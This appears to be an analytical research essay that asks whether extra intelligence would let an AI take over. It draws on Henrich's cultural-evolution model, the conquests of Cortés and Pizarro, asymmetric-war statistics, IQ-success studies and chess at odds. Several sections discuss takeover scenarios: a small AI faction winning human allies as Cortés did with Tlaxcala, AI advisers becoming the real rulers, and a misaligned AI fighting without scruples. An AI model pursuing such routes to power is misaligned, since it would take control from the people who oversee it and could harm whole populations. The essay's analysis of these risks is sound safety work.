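Grace makes a related point by comparing two imaginary adults. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Most of what Bob enjoys was produced by intelligence, but very little of that intelligence was his own. He also benefits from better coordination, since he has banks and instant messaging, whereas Alice's people might manage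 an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence without these advantages gets you "nearly nothing".

Confusing what an individual can do with what a society can do leads to large errors in predictions about AI. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's involvement. Grace argues that if it takes groups of that size to produce fantastic new weapons, we should not expect something a little smarter than one person to produce better ones alone. She allows that one exceptional mind could get far ahead in a field where few people work, or where progress depends on a handful of the most able.

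### A model of how skills survive

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model of how a population can gain or lose a skill without anyone becoming more or less intelligent.

Imagine N people who learn to make fishhooks. Each learner finds the best maker of the previous generation and tries to copy her. Copying is difficult, so most learners end up worse than she was. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that worked. Two numbers describe the process:

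- **α** is how far the most common result falls short of the person copied. It is large when a skill is hard to learn.
- **β** is how much the learners' results vary. It is large when people make very different mistakes.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The change in average skill from one generation to the next then has three parts. The best of N people is better than the average person by β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The most common copy is worse than this best person by α. Finally, a few unusually good copies pull the average above the most common result by β × ε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. Adding these together gives the change in average skill:

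Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The population improves when this is positive and loses the skill when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the smallest population that can keep the skill:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

If α/β is 7, the critical population is exp(6.423), or about 616 learners. Measured in units of β, skill rises by about 0.26 a generation in a population of 800 and falls by about 0.43 in a population of 400. For a harder skill, with α/β of 8, the critical population is about 1,674. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the critical population by about 2.7.

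Variation helps in this model, even though most of it consists of mistakes, because the next generation can ignore the failures and copy the best result. Each additional learner helps less as the group grows. Going from 500 to 1,000 learners adds as much to the rate of improvement as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The rate depends on how many people learn from one another, so two groups that never meet do not improve as fast as one group of their combined size.

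### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had hundreds more. Henrich argues that the islanders lost several skills because they were isolated. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Warm clothing and fishing may have disappeared too, although researchers disagree about whether the Tasmanians had ever fished.

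About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when the Europeans came. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them were learning any given skill, after leaving out children and allowing for men and women doing different work. With 800 learners, the formula implies that people would gradually lose any skill with an α/β ratio above about 7.3, while easier skills could keep improving. He thinks this fits the evidence, since the Tasmanians' stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period.

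Other archaeologists had suggested that the islanders gave up these things because they were not worth having in such a cold, wet place. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is even colder, fished with nets, wore sewn clothing and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. Their population was at least twice as large, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

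Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. The islanders kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which take more skill. Henrich's model predicts the reverse, that harder skills vanish while simple ones survive. The two sides also disagree about the boats, which Vaesen and colleagues call "seaworthy" and Henrich calls "crude".

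Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learned from nobody else, population size would make no difference. People whose skills are declining can also practise more or accept a smaller catch. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology, and only two of them supported an effect of population size.

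In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that learning from parents does not protect small populations from losing skills. Suppose learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and copy their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole formula for the change in skill by p. If p is 0.1, skills grow or decay at a tenth of the speed, but the critical population size stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if everyone learns solely from their parents. They also objected that many of the studies that found no effect of population size counted everyone in a census group, while the theory concerns the number of people who share information, including across group boundaries.

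Some of the critics' own earlier work favours Henrich. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) tested Henrich's model under different assumptions and concluded that it "largely withstands" the changes. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and complex tools. However, *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that some small populations maintain very complex technology.

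Henrich and colleagues have the stronger argument about parents, because a little learning from experts is enough and few societies can have had none. But Tasmania is a weak example of the effect it is famous for. They do not address the bone points in their reply, because they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment whose results went against the model. Participants made paper planes over a series of "generations", learning from one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations when participants learned from one person, but not when they learned from two or four, even though they then had better planes available to copy. The researchers suggest that the extra examples overloaded people's working memory, making it harder to pick out and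 copy what was good. Henrich and colleagues cite other experiments in which larger groups did accumulate more skill. The experiment is also weak evidence about an island with hundreds of potential teachers, because participants learned from at most four people in a short session.

This dispute matters less to the AI argument than its bitterness might suggest, because nobody in the debate claims that groups with better tools had better brains. Vaesen and colleagues offer population pressure, specialisation and environmental risk as alternative explanations for changes in technology. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* concludes that populations with similar mental abilities may leave very different archaeological records.

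### Did culture need better brains first?

An obvious reply is that some difference between human and chimpanzee minds must explain why only humans built cities. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn some techniques from one another, and they have had as long as humans to build up a culture. Cumulative culture may be the immediate source of human power, but people could not have developed it without the right kind of brain.

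The evidence supports a role for individual intelligence. The advantage Herrmann and colleagues found in toddlers was one of individual minds, and learning from others surely counts as part of intelligence on any broad definition. Henrich himself calls cumulative culture a joint product of evolved mental abilities and social conditions. He holds those abilities constant because he is comparing humans with humans. When we compare species, differences in intelligence affect α. A species that copies so badly that α/β is 15 would need about 1.8 million learners in contact with one another to keep a skill that humans, with a ratio of 7, could keep with 616. The paper planes similarly suggest that good examples are of little use to someone who cannot keep track of them.

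The chronology does not rule out a change in human minds either. Hallett and colleagues cite evidence that the set of features that defines living people became fixed only between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Intelligence can't be measured from fossils, so nobody can be sure that the migrants who failed 125,000 years ago thought exactly as we do.

Intelligence was therefore probably necessary for human dominance but not sufficient. Humans' mental advantage over chimpanzees led to dominance only through knowledge that huge numbers of people built up over a very long time. For most of that time, humans had this advantage but were still rather unimpressive, and anyone who met a few of them 200,000 years ago would have had little reason to expect them to take over the planet.

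### What AI can inherit

AI does not have to wait as long, because it does not start in the Stone Age. Grace accepts that AI systems can plausibly get most of humanity's accumulated knowledge by reading the internet. Her best guess is that they will be better than people at extracting this knowledge and coordinating, which could make them stronger than a comparison of individual brains suggests. She admits that the mistake about where human power comes from may then make little difference to the outcome.

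This is a big concession, because it means the slow human start is a poor guide to how long AI would take. A system that has read the internet is much closer to Bob than to Alice, and knows far more than he does. The step that Burke and Wills missed is now on a library's website. Software also avoids the losses in Henrich's model, since a perfect copy has an α of zero. But its β is also zero, so copying alone brings no improvement. New knowledge has to come from further training, or from copies that learn different things and share them.

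Some of what people inherit isn't written down. They pick up habits and customs by living among others, and learn many skills directly from someone who has them. They also inherit objects that contain other people's thinking. Grace's example is a factory, which lets its owner use the work of the people who designed it even if neither the owner nor anyone on the internet could explain all of it. The arrows of Tierra del Fuego are another example. An ethnographer recorded the 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood used to make them, but someone who had read that list would probably still make a bad arrow. Henrich points out that straightening gnarled wood and attaching the feathers take techniques that are hard to work out, and that small errors badly affect how an arrow performs.

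Grace thinks that AI systems could learn from these sources too, if they have the same options as people. An AI might watch experts at work, ask them questions, or practise with a robot and see what goes wrong. Unwritten knowledge is therefore more of a delay than a permanent barrier, and how long the delay lasts depends partly on how much access people give the systems.

Inheriting knowledge also doesn't give an AI the means or permission to act on it. Bob gets his drinks because he has money and a shop will sell to him. An AI could know everything Bob knows without having any of his rights.

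Grace argues that an AI twice as smart as any human would not have technology twice as good as everyone else's, even if people gave it every privilege. It would earn a larger share of the technology that anyone with money can buy. To get far ahead, it would have to match the work of the whole society that produces that technology. She expects a single, somewhat superhuman system to do at most a large part of the work on one research project, not to make human researchers obsolete across many fields. That limit applies to one or a few systems, not to a large population of them.

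## When a few people conquered many, what decided it?

The Spanish conquest of Mexico can show how much an advantage in technology, organisation or experience helps a small force, but not what extra intelligence would add, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. This matters for AI because a capable system with few ways to act in the world would also start out as a small force, and its intelligence would have to give it a similar kind of advantage.

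### Three precedents for takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies how AI might develop, made the case for alarm in a short essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was answering people, including Grace, whom he understood to be arguing that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. His three conquerors had far less power than that. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European troops, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small and fairly poor country.

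Better weapons helped all three, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors would probably have failed to conquer Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He suggests, as a self-described non-expert, that they would have lacked the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from earlier conquests. If so, an AI would need only a similar advantage in these skills over its opponents, not miraculous technology. He imagines a war in which the side with AI advisers beats the side without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

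Albuquerque is the most useful of the three cases, because neither plague nor civil war explains his success and his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. But he wanted ports, not whole empires, and got more support from home than the other two conquerors did. Kokotajlo says he completed his plan by 1513, but that year he attacked Aden, a port near the mouth of the Red Sea, and failed to take it. Peru is a poor example of a quick conquest, since by Kokotajlo's own summary the Spaniards did not secure it until 1572.

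Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the Aztecs, who had never seen a gun, could not have predicted what one would do to them, and that people today may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence would use against them. They are right that being unable to name the weapon is no reason to feel safe. But people can learn quickly once they have seen a new weapon. *Xicotencatl*, a study of the general who led Tlaxcala's army against Cortés, describes how his troops followed a daylight battle with an attack at night. Spanish guns and crossbows fired only a sixth as fast as the Tlaxcaltecs' own weapons and made up for it with accuracy, which was of little use in the dark. Learning this way requires surviving the first encounter, and a superintelligence's lead might be much greater than Spain's.

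### How Cortés won

Cortés had 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. In September 1519 he marched into Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never absorbed. The Tlaxcaltecs and their Otomi neighbours fought him. In one battle, according to *Xicotencatl*, one Spaniard died and sixty were wounded, along with every horse. Tlaxcala then allied with Cortés. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that Tlaxcala offered tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat to.

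Cortés and these allies reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of more than 200,000 people. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés in, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him. In April 1520 about 900 Spaniards under Pánfilo de Narváez landed on the coast with orders to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. Cortés left some of his men in the capital, beat Narváez's much larger force in a surprise attack, and recruited the survivors.

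When Cortés got back, the city had risen against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died, and on the night of 30 June Cortés's army fought its way out. Estimates of its losses range from 800 to 1,200 Spaniards, plus about 4,000 Tlaxcaltecs. Cortés had lost despite using surprise, guns, horses, a hostage and a good deal of cunning. Tlaxcala took the survivors in. If it had turned them away, the expedition would very probably have ended there.

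Smallpox reached the capital that autumn. It killed people on both sides, including Moctezuma's successor and Maxixcatzin, one of the Tlaxcaltec rulers who had made the alliance. Because of the epidemic, Kokotajlo at first added a caveat to his essay, limiting its lesson to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. He has a point about the early stages, because Tlaxcala joined Cortés before the disease arrived. But before smallpox, Cortés had only managed to take Moctezuma hostage and was then driven out of the city. He captured it after the epidemic, although by then he also had more allies and had built 13 small warships to control the lake.

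The final siege began in May 1521. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by the figures Kokotajlo gives, between 80,000 and 200,000 allies. The historian Matthew Restall, in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), says Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. Most of the rest were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs, and many had been subjects of the empire until recently.

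At the end of June, the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68 more, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of Cortés's allies then went home. They came back in July, once hunger and disease had weakened the city and the defenders were retreating. The city surrendered on 13 August. The allies could evidently leave when they thought Cortés was losing, and he had no way to make them stay.

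Kokotajlo writes that Cortés was ruling two years after he invaded. Restall also disputes that the conquest was over by then. He argues that a thousand Spaniards were in no position to control Mexico, that the city-states of Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were best placed to dominate the region, and that the wars of invasion lasted another 26 years.

Historians disagree about how much credit Cortés deserves. HistoryNet, reviewing Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, reports that Restall considers him "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive a civil war among the peoples of Mexico. A review of the same book in Not Even Past calls Cortés and his captains puppets, because Restall argues that Tlaxcala's leaders planned a massacre at Cholula for which Cortés later claimed responsibility. According to ICT, a news site covering Indigenous peoples, Restall still gives technology a role, attributing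 the Aztec defeat to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel.

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that the conquerors weren't especially cunning. If so, he says, his conclusion is even stronger, because they managed without that advantage. This would follow if Cortés's remaining advantages were ones an AI could expect to have. But if they were an epidemic he didn't plan and a civil war he happened to arrive during, then he was lucky, and most people who tried the same thing would fail.

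### The ones who failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to fit. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence. He says he had not heard of Albuquerque until he looked for a third example, which he had predicted he would find. He adds that the conquistadors did not have many failures alongside their few successes.

The prediction is a point in his favour. But someone who searches for another astonishing conquest will find one if it exists, and will not notice the expeditions that failed. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten, led one of these. In 1528 he landed in Florida with about 400 men and 40 horses, which was roughly as many men as Cortés had started with and rather more horses. He marched most of his men inland, lost touch with his ships and found no rich capital to seize. His men took hostages and food, and the Apalachee, whose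 towns they occupied, kept attacking them. The Spaniards ate their horses, built makeshift boats and tried to reach Mexico by sea. Only four of the men who had gone inland reached Mexico eight years later.

Narváez had the same kind of weapons as Cortés, came from the same military tradition and had personal experience of Mexico. But he had no local ally like Tlaxcala, because Florida had no empire whose resentful subjects might want a few hundred Spaniards to help overthrow it. He may also have been a worse commander, and this one comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

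Five centuries earlier, Norse settlers from Greenland had reached North America with iron weapons, which the people there did not have. According to the sagas, which Icelanders wrote down some two hundred years later, the settlers first traded with the inhabitants and then fought them. They left because they decided that they would never be safe there, though the land was good. They had no guns, their colony in Greenland was tiny, and there is no sign that they brought an epidemic.

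In tropical Africa, disease favored the defenders. The Portuguese had forts on the West African coast before Columbus sailed, but for the next three and a half centuries Europeans seldom controlled much of the interior. African states were often strong enough to keep them out, and malaria and yellow fever killed many of those who stayed. *Death by Migration* (1989), the historian Philip Curtin's study of army medical records, reports that British troops in Sierra Leone in the early nineteenth century died at a rate of about 483 per thousand each year, compared with about 15 per thousand for troops in Britain. At that rate, a force of 500 without reinforcements would lose nearly 200 men in its first year, even if no one attacked it.

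Quinine, a drug against malaria, changed this. In 1854 an expedition up the River Niger took it daily and lost nobody to fever, and by the end of the century European states had conquered most of Africa. They had also acquired steamboats and machine guns by then, so quinine wasn't the only cause. But before quinine, Europeans with better guns than Cortés had spent generations on the African coast without making conquests like his. Estimating the value of European weapons from Mexico alone would therefore be misleading. An AI, however, wouldn't catch malaria, and one that could design a pathogen wouldn't have to wait for an epidemic to break out by chance.

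The records of successful conquests are biased too. Spanish conquerors wrote reports of their service to claim rewards from the king, and *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* notes that these reports deliberately understated the native forces. The Tlaxcaltecs wanted privileges from Spain, so an illustrated history they sent to the king shows them greeting Cortés with turkeys at one place. Carballo points out that other sources record fighting there. An Otomi map of the same events shows Spanish horsemen cutting off people's heads.

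A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, 2004) thought Restall was attacking straw men in his earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, because other historians had already dealt with much of what he called myth. Yet a college textbook from 2000, quoted in the American Historical Association's *What the Textbooks Have to Say*, still had Cortés and "a small band of men" bringing down the empire. Kokotajlo says in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that he had read only Wikipedia articles for his essay, and that he then turned to a 1,400-page history from the nineteenth century. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his later reading did not change his overall opinion.

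### How often the weaker side wins

Counting all the wars in a period is a better way to avoid choosing only famous cases. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft did this for wars since 1800 with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

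In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. After the halving, the American advantage is about 50 to 1. Some wars on the list are less lopsided. Because the measure multiplies population by troops, a country with a little over three times as many people and soldiers as its enemy counts as five times as powerful, even after the halving.

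Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title extends the count to 200 wars. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its win rate fell steadily over time.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The last figure means that the stronger side won 21 of 43 wars, so one more win would have put it above half. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Strong countries have therefore failed to win about half of these wars since 1950, but they did not necessarily lose all of the wars they failed to win.

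He thinks the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, as in a conventional battle. An indirect strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do when they avoid battle and wear down an occupying army. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. Delay favours the weaker side because the stronger side expects a quick victory and its public loses patience.

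This can't be the whole explanation for the trend. Arreguín-Toft classified only 8 of the 36 wars after 1950 (22%) as opposite-approach, but the stronger side failed to win about half of the 36. He acknowledges that many civil and colonial wars left no record of the forces or strategies used, and that a correlation would not prove his theory even if the data were perfect.

These results give only limited support to the idea that a weak AI could defeat strong human governments. The weaker side in these wars was usually defending its own country, and it won if the invader gave up and left. North Vietnam, for example, did not have to occupy Washington to win. An AI that wanted to control humanity's future would have to conquer, and outlasting an opponent's patience is of limited use for that. Arreguín-Toft also left out wars in which the balance of forces became much more equal along the way.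 Cortés fought that kind of war, turning 500 men into an army of perhaps 200,000, so the study is little help in judging the route that Kokotajlo worries about.

If AI systems had already become the stronger side, any hope the figures offer people as guerrillas would depend on the AI's restraint. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population to support them, and they leave their families and farms within the enemy's reach. Arreguín-Toft found that the stronger side tended to win when it was willing to attack civilians. Russia defeated the mountain peoples of the Caucasus in 1859 after cutting down the forests that sheltered them. A misaligned AI would have no voters to grow tired of a war, and might have no scruples about how it fought.

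### Why the allies helped

Spaniards made up less than 1% of the army at the siege, which Restall uses to show that they did not conquer Mexico by themselves. Yet they ended up ruling the country, which should worry anyone who expects a small AI faction to be harmless. Even if the Tlaxcaltecs were using Cortés, they and their descendants became subjects of the Spanish king.

Carballo explains that a victorious city-state in central Mexico normally demanded taxes and recognition of its dominance, and left the losers to run their own politics, religion and economy. Tlaxcala's leaders had good reason to expect similar terms, with themselves near the top. But Spain was building an empire that ruled its subjects directly, and nothing in the leaders' experience had prepared them for that. Moctezuma made a comparable mistake. According to the Kirkus review of Restall's later book, he thought he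 could manage the Spaniards and use them to strengthen his own rule.

The harm from the alliance also took a long time to appear. Tlaxcala got some of what it had bargained for, including recognition as a partly self-governing "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, and its warriors went on helping Spain conquer other peoples from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. Meanwhile, more Spaniards kept arriving and epidemics kept killing the native population, until the Spaniards, who had been one small force among many, became impossible to remove.

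The expeditions suggest that a small force with an advantage usually needs other people's cooperation, which they can refuse or withdraw, and often needs luck as well. But people may cooperate without wanting it to rule if they have a more urgent enemy, as each side would in Kokotajlo's war between people with AI advisers and people without them.

An AI might find it harder to recruit such helpers today, because people have some protection that Tlaxcala lacked. They build the AI themselves, can study it before they rely on it, and know what happened in Mexico. But they might accept its help even if they know the danger. By 1519 Tlaxcala had been fighting enemies on every side for decades, and a government losing a war today might also accept a powerful ally that it had good reason to distrust.

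## How far does extra intelligence go when other advantages are missing?

Two sources of evidence come closer than the conquests to isolating the effect of intelligence. Researchers have compared the test scores of very large numbers of people with their later earnings and achievements, and chess programs have played humans after giving up a piece.

Grace expects extra intelligence to be of limited value without other advantages. She accepts that intelligence helps people gain power, but says that money, social standing, allies, a reputation for honesty and not being discriminated against help too. She knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually outweigh a deficit in all the others.

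### Test scores, income and office

The sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled studies comparing people's intelligence test scores with their later success. His *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015) lists his results alongside those of other researchers who had pooled studies on related questions. The results are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher test score also does better in life, assuming that scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve.

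| Outcome | Studies | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 59 | 0.56 | 69% |
| Status of occupation | 45 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 65 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Income | 31 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Success in negotiation | 5 | 0.07 | 52% |

The income figure covers 58,758 people. Intelligence predicts income only weakly, as do the other factors on Strenze's list. Parents' income has the same correlation of 0.20, conscientiousness has 0.07, and level of education, the best predictor, has 0.29. Intelligence is therefore one of the more useful advantages a person can have, but it is far from decisive. The negotiation figure covers only 862 people, but it matters here because an AI with few affordances would have to get most of what it needed by bargaining.

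Correlations like these might exaggerate the effect of intelligence, since a comfortable home could raise both test scores and income. Strenze reviews studies that controlled for parents' education, occupation and income. Intelligence still predicted success in those studies, and so did family background.

Wealth is closer to power than income is, because people can accumulate it and use it to hire others. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year among Americans in their forties. A person with an IQ of 130 would earn roughly $7,000 to $18,500 more than someone with an IQ of 100. But he found no statistically detectable relationship between IQ and wealth. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that the study covered 7,403 people and 11% of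 those with an IQ above 125 sometimes missed payments on their bills. Zagorsky held several other factors constant, which can hide part of an effect. For example, if intelligence makes people richer by getting them more schooling, comparing people with equal schooling won't show that effect.

Sweden has much better data on people at the top, because for decades its army tested nearly all young men at about 18. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched these scores with the records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. Mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament about 0.84, which correspond to IQs of about 110 and 113. The politicians' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population, so family background explains only part of their advantage.

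The typical member of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above average on the cognitive test, which still leaves about a fifth of men with higher scores. Many of those men presumably never wanted the job, which is a real weakness in using such data to judge an AI that did want power. Comparing candidates with one another partly avoids this problem, since everyone on a ballot wanted office to some degree. Scores rose steadily from losing candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament, so intelligence, or something that goes with it, helped at each step. But the top positions did not go only to the most intelligent. Academic economists and political scientists scored higher than mayors on the cognitive test but had some of the lowest scores for leadership, which army psychologists had rated in an interview.

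Business leaders show much the same pattern. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the army's data on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. Personality was the best predictor. For every head of a large company, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination than the median head but did not get such a job during the seven years of the study. The median head was in the top 0.1% for income, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies receive.

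Swedish records suggest that intelligence stops mattering near the top of the pay scale. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 men and found that average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the study covered only cognitive skills and only men in Sweden.

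Finland's army also tested its conscripts, but the Finnish data don't show the plateau. In a preliminary draft, Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) found that average ability in Finland rose faster towards the top of the earnings scale. He could not explain why two such similar countries differed. Even in Finland, though, the average man in the top 1% of earners scored at only the 80th percentile, much like a Swedish member of parliament. The plateau is therefore too uncertain to rely on, but in both countries top earners tend to be fairly bright rather than the very brightest.

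Terviö also cites contrary evidence from a study of Finnish inventors. About 7% of men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median. Intelligence may therefore matter much more for inventing technology than for gaining money or votes. This is relevant to the fast route to takeover because that route depends on technology, although an inventor may not control how an invention is used, as happened with Trevithick.

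### Do people differ too little?

One objection is that these people differ too little in intelligence. If all humans fall within a narrow range, a study of them cannot show what a mind far outside that range could do, just as a study of adult men's heights could not show the advantage of being ten metres tall.

Grace responds with the example of chess. By her figures, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while an amateur is 400 to 2,800 points better than a player who moves at random. The human range is therefore large compared with the distance below it. Computers also took decades to cross that range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997.

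This reply is weaker than it looks. Grace says the figures for random play come from guesses on an internet forum, and they vary too widely to support much. Ratings also measure skill, which takes years of practice, so two equally intelligent people can be 1,500 points apart because one has studied openings since she was six. And the argument is about the distance below humans, whereas the objection is about the distance above them, which in chess turned out to be considerable. Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2,882, and the best chess programs are now listed well above 3,500, though their ratings come from playing one another.

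The data on human intelligence don't show what a vastly superhuman system could achieve. They are much better evidence about a slightly superhuman one, which would be just outside the range researchers have measured. If people who are much more intelligent than their neighbours get better jobs and modestly higher incomes, a system with a slightly larger advantage probably couldn't take control of a country.

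Someone with more intelligence but fewer other advantages might still catch up over time. Grace separates two assumptions by imagining Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who has more of everything else. The first is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share of it later. The second is that Charlotte's intelligence will bring her a larger share later even if David starts with more. Suppose David begins with a thousand times Charlotte's resources and his grow by 5% a year. She needs about 148 years to catch up if hers grow by 10% a year, and about 19 if they grow by 50%. Anyone who holds the second assumption therefore has to show that intelligence produces a large and lasting difference in growth, and that David will not notice and stop her.

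### Chess with a piece missing

In chess at odds, the stronger player starts without one of the pieces. This is the kind of unequal start that Patel complained games leave out, and here we can measure its effect.

Chess ratings use a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent should score about 76%, one rated 400 points higher about 91%, and one rated 800 points higher about 99%. The formula also converts a score into a rating difference, so a player who scores a fraction E is performing 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)) points better than the opponent.

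In January 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him a different small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or a few free moves. Komodo won 2½–1½. But in 2020 it lost 5–1 to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon when it started each of their six games without one of its knights.

Smerdon's rating was about 2,500 and Komodo's about 3,400, so the formula would give Komodo more than 99% of the points in level games. Without a knight, it got 17%. Smerdon's 5–1 score means that he performed about 280 points better than Komodo, which was therefore playing at a level of about 2,220. Playing without the knight had lowered its level by nearly 1,200 points, and it would have needed a rating lead of about that size to break even. This estimate is rough because there were only six games. If one more had gone Komodo's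 way, making the score 4–2, the estimated drop would have been about 1,000 points.

From 2024, the volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, another very strong program, offered versions specially prepared to play without a knight, a rook or a queen. The knight version beats grandmasters at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The queen version loses to strong players but beats many club players, and the rook version falls in between. The same arithmetic shows how much losing each piece weakens a program. If a program rated 3,500 at full strength breaks even with players rated 2,700 when it lacks a knight, losing the knight lowers its strength by 800 points. If it breaks even with players rated 2,000 when it lacks a queen, losing the queen lowers its strength by 1,500.

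Part of Leela's improvement on Komodo comes from faster games, which leave people less time to think, but much of it comes from a change of approach. An ordinary program chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply as well as it would. When it is a knight down, it rates every move as losing and may let the opponent trade pieces until the extra knight decides the game. The specially prepared versions choose moves on the basis that the opponent will make mistakes, so they avoid trades and keep the position complicated. Someone who concluded in 2020 that a grandmaster with an extra knight was safe from any machine would have been wrong within five years, under the same rules of chess.

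However, no amount of skill would be enough against perfect play, because a side with an extra knight can normally force a win. The machine recovers from its handicap only when its opponent makes mistakes, so how large a disadvantage intelligence can overcome depends on how often the other side makes them and how serious they are.

Chess could mislead us about takeover in either direction. It overstates what a machine's intelligence can achieve because the rules are known, both players see the whole board, and the program can practise against itself millions of times at no risk. Its opponent has to play, one move at a time, and can't call for help or switch it off. A misaligned AI would also start at a much greater disadvantage than a chess program missing a knight, because it would have only what people had let it use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns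 more generally against mistaking exceptional performance on a cognitive task for evidence of a complete pathway to extinction.

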